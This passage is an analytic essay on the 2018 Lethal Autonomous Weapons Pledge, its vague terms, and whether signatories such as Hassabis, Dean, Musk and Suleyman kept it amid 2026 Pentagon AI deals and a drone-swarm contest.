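# The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge and whether its signatories kept it

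## What the pledge says, who signed it and what it leaves open

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is a short public statement whose signatories promise to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on the attack. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Stockholm. Earlier that year, Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, and Elon Musk's companies entered a contest to build drone-swarm software. Both events raised the question of whether signatories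 were keeping their word.

In the institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries at launch. The page stayed open for signatures, and its counter stood at 5,218 by 2026.

The best-known signatories are Musk and the three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research and machine intelligence work, also signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Google DeepMind is the first organisation listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* page, ahead of University College London and the robot maker Clearpath. Google, its parent company Alphabet, SpaceX and Tesla are not among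 the organisations, although SpaceX and Tesla appear in the description beside Musk's name. Dozens of Google and DeepMind engineers signed as individuals. The list is the output of a web form, and its totals are approximate because the organisations include entries called "founder" and "Journal" and at least two firms appear twice.

The signatories call on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because these were absent in 2018, they also promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Their moral reason is that machines would make life-and-death decisions for which other people, or nobody, would be culpable. Their practical reason is that the weapons would make killing less risky and harder to trace, and that a single group could start an arms race that the world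 has no technical tools or institutions to manage.

The pledge followed two letters on autonomous weapons. In 2015, also at IJCAI, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and Suleyman, asked the states that discuss weapons treaties at the United Nations to find a way to protect the world from these systems. In both letters, the signatories asked others to act. The 2015 researchers also wrote that most of their colleagues had no interest in building AI weapons, but they did not commit themselves to anything. The 2018 pledge repeated the request (Fortune, 2018) and added a commitment by the signatories themselves.

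Conn presented the pledge as the first time that AI leaders had taken "concrete action", and Tegmark spoke of a shift "from talk to action". "Action" overstates it, since signing required nobody to cancel a contract or leave a job. Still, the change of subject from "governments" to "we" matters a good deal, because people can break a promise about their own conduct but not a request to the UN.

The stated reason for the promise still holds. In November 2026 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva for a week. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord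 by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the matter to another forum and said "the vast majority" of countries want to start negotiating a binding instrument. In 2018 Conn had counted 26 governments in favour of some type of ban. The two figures measure different things, but political support seems to have grown a lot while the law has not changed.

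### Which weapons count

The signed text describes the weapons only briefly, as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's announcement defines them more fully, as weapons that can "identify, target, and kill a person, without a human 'in-the ...". Conn explains that this means no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. Conn excludes the drones of 2018, because people control them, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

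Both exclusions are in the announcement but not in the pledge, and the first 2,400 people signed before the announcement came out. The organisers' definition still fits the signatories' first point of agreement, which concerns the decision to take a human life. That makes it hard to defend a stricter reading, which would apply the phrase about selecting and engaging targets on its own and so cover the anti-missile gun.

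The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category is wider than the organisers' because the target can be a radar or an empty boat as well as a person. It also explicitly includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, if they can pick and attack targets with no further input. The organisers' definition probably covers those weapons too when they kill people, since a person who failed to stop a strike has not authorised it, but the phrase "in the loop" is vague enough to dispute this.

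The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Software may find, track, identify and prioritize possible targets and time the shot, provided that the operator still decides which to attack.

The pledge and the department's directive differ even more in how they treat the weapons they label autonomous. Signatories renounce lethal autonomous weapons, while the department reviews them. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack are exempt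 from the review if they target objects and not people, which makes them similar to the defensive systems that Conn set aside. The directive doesn't ban any weapons, although Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a widespread misperception inside and outside the department that it does. Its general requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no number or test for "appropriate". A weapon can therefore pass every American review and still be one that the signatories renounced. This matters for any-lawful-use terms, the contract terms that let a government use an AI model for any purpose it holds to be lawful.

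The American wording is also due to change, though a new definition cannot alter what the signatories promised in 2018. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

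### A precommitment with parts missing

A promise like this one is a precommitment, which binds people now to a later action so that it will be harder to back out. Some precommitments work mechanically, as when a saver who expects to be tempted puts money into an account that charges for early withdrawals. A public pledge works through reputation, because signatories expect to lose face if they break it. This requires other people to know what the signatories have committed to and to notice when they fail to do it, and the pledge does little to help with either.

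The pledge has no trigger, meaning an event that obliges a signatory to act. A promise to abstain doesn't need one when only the signatory's own work is in question. An engineer asked to write targeting code for a killer drone knows that the promise applies. It is less clear when the promise applies if the engineer's employer signs a contract with a defence ministry. It could be when the contract is signed, when the ministry first tests the software in a weapon, or when the weapon kills someone. The pledge doesn't specify which, or what the signatory must then do. Protesting internally, moving to other work and resigning would all be consistent with it, and so, on a narrow reading, would carrying on as before. A resignation pledge, which is a public promise to leave an employer if it does a stated thing, would specify both the event and the response, but the 2018 signatories did not make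 one.

The pledge has no monitor and no formal penalty, so a signatory that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Because much military software is secret, outsiders depend on leaks and voluntary company disclosures to check compliance.

The pledge has no end date. The words "currently being absent" suggest that the promise would lapse once governments passed strong laws, but it has no explicit provision for this. The question has no practical effect for now because no such laws are in sight. The lack of a procedure for withdrawing is a more awkward problem. Someone who signed in 2018 and has since concluded that democracies need these weapons can renounce the pledge publicly or quietly ignore it, in which case others won't know that their position has changed.

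These gaps probably helped the pledge attract signatories. Far fewer would have signed a text that included a duty to resign. But the gaps also mean that almost any accusation of breach turns into an argument about what the words meant.

### Three questions and three invented cases

Whether a signatory kept the pledge depends on whether the system in question is a lethal autonomous weapon and whether the signatory's conduct amounts to participation or support. If the signatory is an organisation, it also depends on whether the signature binds its parent company or later managers.

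Conn's definition mostly settles which weapons the pledge covers. "Participate" is easier to interpret than "support", since it plainly covers people who design, build, sell or operate such weapons. On the broadest reading, "support" includes every taxpayer whose government buys them, which nobody can have meant. If it covers only knowing help with a specific weapon, it excludes a supplier who provides a general-purpose model and deliberately avoids asking how it will be used. A reasonable reading between these two is that help counts as support if the signatory knows, or could easily find out, that it is likely to end up in such a weapon, and has some power to withhold it. Others will draw the line elsewhere, and the pledge's text does not settle the question.

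A subsidiary cannot ordinarily commit its parent, because the parent controls the subsidiary, so Google DeepMind's signature does not by itself cover Google. It does continue to cover Google DeepMind when the management changes. An organisation's promises, like its debts, normally outlast the managers who made them; otherwise any new chief executive could cancel them. An individual's signature still applies when that person changes jobs.

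Now imagine an AI company that signed the pledge and whose parent did not. The parent sells the company's model to a defence ministry.

In one version, the ministry uses the model to summarise intercepted messages and field reports in a digest for analysts each morning. The model selects no targets and fires nothing, so it is not a lethal autonomous weapon under the organisers' definition, and the American directive does not apply because it is not a weapon system. The company has kept the pledge. The signatories never promised to avoid working with armies, though people may still object to the company doing so. The company would break the pledge only if it knew that the ministry was feeding the digests into a weapon that acted on them without human intervention.

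Suppose instead that the model ranks targets and an officer approves each strike. On paper this is also permitted, because a person makes the final decision and the Department of Defense lists prioritising targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Whether it keeps the pledge depends on how much the officer really decides. If the officer gets 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, each one gets just under 29 seconds. An officer who accepts nearly all of them at that speed has formally approved each strike, but the signatories' principle was that the decision to kill "should never be delegated to a machine", and it is fair to ask whether the officer or the model is deciding. If the design changes slightly, so that strikes go ahead unless the officer objects within ten seconds, the officer is supervising an autonomous weapon in the department's own terms. The CSIS analysts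 argue for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would make the ranking software part of a weapon from the start. Under the definition of 2018, a company has kept its promise if its model ranks targets for an officer with the time and information to refuse, but it has a much weaker case if it knows that strikes are approved without real review.

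In the last version, the model runs on an armed drone, picks out people and attacks them with no one approving the strike. This is a lethal autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the organisers'. (If the drone only rammed other uncrewed drones, it would still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but would fall outside the organisers'.) If the company's engineers adapted the model for the drone, they participated in the weapon's development and the company broke the pledge. If the ministry adapted a general-purpose model by itself, the question is whether the company supported the weapon, which depends on what it knew and whether it could have refused. The company can point out that its parent signed the contract and never signed the pledge. That is a fair defence of the sale, but a poor defence of the company's own researchers if they keep improving the model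 for the ministry after they learn where it is running.

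## Whether Google DeepMind's signatories broke the pledge

Google DeepMind is in nearly the same position as the company in the invented cases. It signed the pledge, but its parent did not and sells Google DeepMind's models to a defence ministry. Unlike in those cases, outsiders don't know what the ministry does with the models. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. When Google signed the classified deal in April 2026, Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chief executive, Legg was one of its senior scientists, and Dean was Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini. Suleyman had left Google by then.

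### From the 2014 sale to the classified deal

DeepMind's founders had secured a broader promise four years before the pledge. According to Hassabis, the 2014 agreement to sell the company to Google barred any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", as quoted in Turner (2026), *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. TIME described the promise in 2024 as covering military and surveillance use. Neither source quotes the contract itself. The condition no longer held by April 2025, when Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis about sales of DeepMind's technology to militaries including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis did not dispute the sales but denied having compromised, and said the world had become "a much more dangerous place".

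Turner says that Google DeepMind broke its founding promise, which seems fair. But that promise covered all military work, so Google could abandon it without anyone at DeepMind being involved with autonomous weapons. Showing that the signatories broke the pledge, which is narrower, requires separate evidence.

Google made another promise in its AI principles in June 2018, six weeks before the pledge. The principles ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them, and surveillance that violated international norms. Kelleher (2018) noted that it was unclear which weapons had such a "principal purpose". Google also reportedly said that it had softened a passage on harmful applications because it could not control every use of its technology. The same argument is important to the defence of the 2026 deal.

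On 4 February 2025 Google removed both bans, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The post defended the new principles on the grounds that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported. A column in Business Standard that month noted that Hassabis had signed the pledge and concluded that the promise "hasn't counted for much". Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answers that this contradicts Hassabis's own announcement of the changes. Turner is right that the principles changed, because a rule to weigh benefits against harms can allow a weapon that a ban would rule out. But Turner goes too far in listing the 2025 update among the things that appear to violate the pledge, because removing a ban on weapons work is not itself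 weapons work.

The work grew in steps. In 2024 Google answered a protest letter from DeepMind staff by saying the work in question was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. By March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, Google had deployed Gemini agents on unclassified systems to the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

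By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Google accepted the terms, and Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) puts the signing at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April.

### What Google agreed to

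Google has confirmed the deal but few of its terms. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its Pentagon contract and was providing API access, which lets the department's software query Google's models. Google called providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security" in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that on 1 May the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on classified networks.

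The terms that matter most for the pledge come from The Information, a technology news site. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* and The Next Web relay them as follows:

- The government may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control".
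- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) points out that Google has never confirmed specific terms and that the phrase about any lawful purpose came from a single anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed "all lawful use", though it could be the same person. The argument over whether the signatories broke the pledge therefore depends on wording that the public has seen only in fragments.

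If the fragments are accurate, the restriction on weapons is weak. Experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that the words "should not" place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

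Even if the clause were binding, it would fall short of the pledge. The clause covers target selection as well as the strike, but it allows autonomous weapons that have "appropriate" oversight and doesn't define "appropriate". A weapon that attacks people unless a supervising officer steps in arguably has oversight, yet it probably counts as a lethal autonomous weapon under the organisers' definition.

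### The case for breach

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, campaigned inside the company against the deal and left on 9 June 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July, Turner writes that the American military wants AI in lethal autonomous weapons, that Google signed away its ability to restrict how the military uses its models, and that the signatories chose to stay and keep improving those models. Turner thinks this looks very much like supporting the development of such weapons.

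There is good evidence that the Pentagon, Google's customer, wants autonomous weapons. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 3.6 per cent of the total. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits clearly signals that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This is weaker evidence than the budget request, because a defence ministry might refuse to give any supplier a say over operations, whatever it planned to build. Still, nobody at Google could have thought that the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons.

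Turner rejects the defence that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The government will not tell Google when Gemini has helped to choose a target, and Turner notes that even Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. This is the best point in the essay. If signatories broke the pledge only when they knew of a particular weapon, an employer could protect all of them by agreeing to terms under which it never finds out, and no supplier of classified systems could ever be in breach. It is hard to believe that people who promised not to "support" these weapons meant to allow that.

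Turner also rejects two excuses. The first is that Hassabis and Dean may have done everything they could to stop the deal. Turner replies that a pledge binds even when keeping it requires personal sacrifice, so a failed effort to stop the deal would not release them. The second is that senior people do more good by staying and influencing the company. Turner asks what that influence achieved, given that the deal contained no binding concession to employees with ethical objections. This isn't conclusive, since Google might have signed a worse deal without them, as Turner partly concedes, but a signatory who stays in order to have influence should be able to show some evidence of it.

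Turner sees three honest options for a signatory who is still at Google: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. This position is easier to defend than the charge that signatories broke the pledge, because it applies even if Turner is wrong about what "support" means. A signatory who thinks the word covers only work on a specific weapon could say so in a paragraph.

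### The case against

Nobody has produced evidence that Gemini has selected and attacked people without human approval, or that the Pentagon is building a weapon in which it would. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan in May 2026 that models like Gemini were too large and too slow to run on something like a drone. However, a model in a data centre can pick targets for a drone that it doesn't run on. The researcher was worried about the precedent for more capable systems. On this view, what Turner calls support is only a risk of future support.

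After the deal, a Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google's earlier withdrawal from a Pentagon contest closely related to the pledge gives this statement some weight. The $100 million contest was for technology to command drone swarms by voice. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would go no further, even though it had advanced in the contest. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

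The withdrawal gives the defence only limited support. It shows that Google can recognise weapons work and turn it down when the customer describes the work in advance. Under the classified deal, the customer doesn't have to do so, which leaves Google with no description to review.

The strongest argument for the signatories is that Gemini is a general tool. Soldiers can use it to translate documents, plan deliveries or find flaws in software, and its makers did not design it to kill anyone. Google DeepMind also gives away smaller models, called Gemma, under a licence that lets anyone use them, including armies. If supplying a general model that a military might put in a weapon counts as support, then so does publishing an open model or the research behind it. Thousands of academics and engineers signed the pledge in 2018 and went on publishing such work. They can't all have broken their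 word, so breaking the pledge must require a closer connection to a weapon.

The classified deal ties Google more closely to its customer than a free download would. Google has a contract with one customer whose interest in autonomous weapons is public, and it has reportedly promised to change the model's safeguards on request, which is a continuing service. The July 2025 contracts also went beyond the sale of a finished product. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records on the four companies' deals, which Biddle obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The records describe prototypes for uses from "warfighting" to logistics, with each company and the department exchanging information. The prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. None of this shows work on a weapon that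 kills without approval, but it makes it hard to compare Google to a seller that doesn't know its customers.

Hassabis defended Google's shift on military AI by arguing that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely able to (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, Axios, February 2025). His examples were defences against cyber and biological attacks. In the interview with Perrigo, he distinguished such bespoke work from AI that had become a commodity available to everyone. A person can consistently defend hospitals against hackers for a democratic government and refuse to build killer drones for it. But Google sold the Pentagon far more than cyber defence. For the remaining uses, the argument about democracies is a reason to think the pledge was a mistake, though it is irrelevant to whether anyone kept it.

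### What the signatories have said and done

Hassabis made his clearest statement in the February 2025 interview with Axios. He said he was on record as believing that we should not have lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them", and added, "That's just a reality." He was restating the opinion behind the pledge, but he did not mention the promise. TechSpot reported that at a company meeting in January 2026 he was comfortable with Google's support for democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Hassabis does not appear to have explained in public how the April deal fits the pledge, and Legg does not appear to have commented on the pledge since the deal.

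In February 2026, two months before Google signed and during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Dean wrote on X that the position behind the 2018 signature had not changed, according to AI Directory. Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* also reports that Dean reshared the old open letter and opposed mass surveillance of Americans. Dean then signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which no other Google executive is known to have done. Dean therefore has the best record of public opposition among the signatories, and cannot be defended as having forgotten the promise or quietly given it up.

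On 5 August 2026, 100 days after the deal, Google announced that Dean was leaving. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis) that Dean wanted "to try something new" after 27 years. Dean and three other senior Google researchers were starting a company called Discovery Loop, with Google as a founding investor and cloud provider. Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Neither Pichai's memo nor Hassabis's mentions the Pentagon or the pledge, and no public evidence connects either to Dean's departure. Other employees said they left because of the deal, including the engineer in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

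Turner has since credited Dean with honouring the pledge by leaving, while acknowledging that the reason is unknown. The reason may not matter much, because people can keep a promise to abstain without explaining why. But Pichai wrote that Google and the new company would collaborate on machine-learning systems and infrastructure. On Turner's broad reading of "support", improving Gemini counts because the Pentagon might put Gemini in a weapon. Improving the systems on which Google trains Gemini could then count too. Either Dean's departure doesn't fully satisfy the pledge, or the broad reading needs a limit that Turner has not supplied. The departure also doesn't settle whether Dean kept the pledge during the 100 days before it.

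On the same day, Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over the development of Gemini. Hassabis gave up daily operations but still advises on models and research, so the move reduces any participation on his part but does not end it.

### Where the two sides part

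The dispute is partly about the word "support". Turner applies it to general work on a model when the buyer wants autonomous weapons and the seller has given up its right to refuse. The defence applies it only to work on a weapon. Drafts or letters from 2018 showing what the organisers and signatories meant would help to settle this. It would also help if Hassabis or Legg said plainly what they thought they were promising. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (February 2026) praises those who insisted on "meaningful human control", but this doesn't help, because it concerns how a weapon works and not who counts as helping to make it.

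Google's classified-network contract would help more, but in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release it. If it shows that Google DeepMind's staff adapt Gemini to choose targets without human approval, the laboratory has participated in developing such a weapon, and the meaning of "support" hardly matters. If it shows only that Google's cloud division keeps an ordinary model running, the general-tool defence becomes much stronger. The public evidence does not yet establish a breach under the middle reading of "support" proposed earlier. Hassabis and Dean probably had some power to withhold their help, but nobody has shown that their help is likely to be used in such a weapon.

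The two sides also disagree about whether a supplier is excused if it doesn't know how its technology is used. The criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness is a useful comparison. It allows a court to treat people as knowing something if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A supplier that asked about the use and got no answer has a much better excuse than one that preferred not to ask. The Next Web reports that Google cannot see the requests or answers on isolated classified networks, but Google's statement refers to access "including on Google infrastructure", so it is unclear what its staff can observe.

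Judging this requires the record of the negotiations, including whether Google sought audits or reports on use, whether the Pentagon refused, and what Google's reviewers told Hassabis, Legg and Dean before the signing. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with oversight mechanisms, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their verdict. If the staff dropped the proposal without raising any of it with the Pentagon, Google's leaders will find it hard to claim that they had no way of knowing.

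## What Musk and the other signatories did

Musk's companies appear to have come closer to building a weapon than Google has. In February 2026, Manson reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the Pentagon had chosen SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI to compete in the $100 million drone-swarm contest that Google had left a few days earlier. Manson relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the report.

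### The drone-swarm contest

The contest opened on 13 January. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that seeks out technology start-ups, invited companies to build an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Most drones now need at least one trained operator each. With an orchestrator, one person without special training could direct a whole formation.

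Companies advance through a series of sprints and drop out if they fail one. Those that perform well can move straight to follow-on contracts. Manson describes five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to tests with real vehicles. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

Both phrases matter a great deal for the pledge, and both are ambiguous. Drones that share "target-related awareness" might be passing on the position of a tank that an officer has picked, or finding the tank themselves. "Termination" could mean ending the flight or destroying the target. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* paraphrases the later phases as target acquisition and engagement. This is a natural reading, since a Pentagon official said at the launch that the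 software would affect the drones' "lethality", but it goes further than the words Manson quotes.

The contest has run well past its planned six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Pentagon was still promising to publish the contest's results "at its completion". The announcement named no winner, so it is unclear whether SpaceX got past the first sprint or whether any company has reached the last phase. A company that left after the software phase would have contributed much less to a weapon than one that took a swarm from launch to termination.

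### Would a person still decide on each attack?

Pentagon officials insist that people will stay in charge. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in the launch announcement that the human is "the ethical decision maker" and must always understand what the system is doing and why. According to NextGen Defense, the swarms must also stay within constraints that the operator sets. Neither requirement means that someone approves each strike. An operator can understand why a drone is attacking someone without having decided that it should, and can limit the area of an attack without choosing whom to attack there.

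The sample orders in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) illustrate the problem. One tells five craft to take up a formation, which delegates no decision about killing. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and await further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to judge what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what the drones should do if one crosses the line. If they report it and wait, a person still decides whether to attack. If they attack, the software has decided who falls under the operator's rule.

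Replacing a soldier with software removes the human judgement that the signatories wanted to keep. A defender of the contest could say that commanders have always given soldiers orders like this, but a soldier who sees a figure cross the line can recognise a child or a man with his hands up and decide to hold fire.

Unreliable communications make this harder. The contest guidance requires the orchestrator to work with an intermittent connection, and Breaking Defense points out that jamming or terrain might stop it from reaching a human. The guidance also requires the software to show operators accurately how much contact they have, to prevent "false assumptions of control". A drone that loses its link might fly home, finish an already approved attack, or pick a new target. Only the last would clearly make it a lethal autonomous weapon under the organisers' definition. A designer could prevent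 this by blocking new attacks whenever the link fails, but the published guidance quoted by Breaking Defense contains no such rule.

A test from the same month shows how hard it is to judge these systems from outside. On 8 January, in what appeared to be a related Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, one drone led three expendable ones into three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, a person rather than the machine chose what to attack, and the swarm was semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms.

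Some people close to the contest share the worry. Several of Manson's sources said generative AI should only translate commands, not control how the drones behave. Several were concerned about what would happen if it turned speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop, a possibility they evidently didn't think the contest had ruled out.

### Musk's responsibility

Whatever the swarm turns out to be, Musk is much more closely connected to it than Hassabis or Dean is to the Pentagon's use of Gemini. The orchestrator is software for directing military drones, so Musk can't argue that SpaceX merely sold a general tool. SpaceX and xAI never signed the pledge, but Musk did, and people who promise not to help make something can't avoid the promise by having a company they control make it. Musk runs both companies, so he could have stopped the bid even if he had no hand in it.

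Other companies limited their involvement. OpenAI, which did not sign the pledge as an organisation, supported a successful bid by the defence software company Applied Intuition. Under the bid document that Bloomberg reviewed, OpenAI's technology would only convert commanders' instructions into digital ones. It would not fly the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. OpenAI said that the technology was open-source, so in practice the limit would depend on its partners respecting it. Manson's sources expected SpaceX and xAI to work on the entire project.

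This was a departure for Musk, who also signed the 2015 open letter and has argued against making "new tools for killing people". SpaceX has long launched military satellites, but it had not focused on software for offensive weapons. In *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, Tangermann compares the pledge with the contest and concludes that government money has seemingly become too lucrative for Musk to stay consistent. That motive is a guess, but a plausible one, since Manson describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and earning little compared with SpaceX. The motive also doesn't determine whether Musk broke the pledge, because a signatory could break or keep it for either commercial or patriotic reasons.

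SpaceX and xAI did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Musk's statement on their merger that month covered rockets, satellites and free speech but not drone swarms. Musk's best defence is that the operator will name every target and the software will work out how to reach it. His companies would then be helping to build a lethal weapon, but not an autonomous one, and he would have kept the pledge. A weaker defence is that China or another rival will build such swarms anyway. The signatories knew in 2018 that others might build these weapons, which is why they also asked for laws, and they did not make their own restraint conditional on anyone else's.

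The pledge covers "development", so Musk could break it without delivering a working swarm. If the Pentagon wants software that picks out people and attacks them without approval, and SpaceX knowingly works towards that, even the early code would breach the pledge. The public evidence shows that Musk's companies entered a contest that could lead to such software, but not that they have written any. Whether he broke the pledge is therefore disputed, but the case against him is stronger than the case against any of Google's signatories, because the only serious doubt is about the weapon.

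### Suleyman and Clearpath

Mustafa Suleyman's position resembles that of the Google signatories. He joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its AI division, and Microsoft has its own agreement to supply AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. During the dispute over Anthropic, Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner notes that Google did not. The brief is evidence that Microsoft would oppose the government in public, but a company can object to a competitor's punishment and still accept the terms the competitor refused.

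Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models, including OpenAI's. Suleyman's teams have contributed little if the Pentagon uses only those. But if it uses models his teams trained, under terms that give Microsoft no say over targeting, the same argument about "support" applies to Suleyman as to Hassabis.

Clearpath Robotics is a different sort of signatory because it makes mobile robots. In 2014, four years before the pledge, the Canadian company publicly promised not to build killer robots. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy also signed the pledge as an individual. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. The sale left Clearpath's promise in place but did not extend it to Rockwell.

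Selling to armed forces would not in itself break that promise, because a wheeled robot that carries supplies or searches for mines doesn't select anyone to kill. But Clearpath sells mobile platforms to which customers add their own sensors and equipment, so an army or a contractor could arm one later. Under the middle reading of "support", Clearpath would be in breach if it sold robots when it knew or could easily find out that the customer was likely to turn them into autonomous weapons. Judging the company would require details of its military customers and what they told it, not just a list of defence contracts.

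### Russell and Bengio

The complaint against Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who have no comparable business with the Pentagon, is that they stayed quiet. Turner says he asked both of them for public statements at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI on 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits. Russell chairs the association's steering committee. Bengio's office replied that he would not make a statement and gave no reason.

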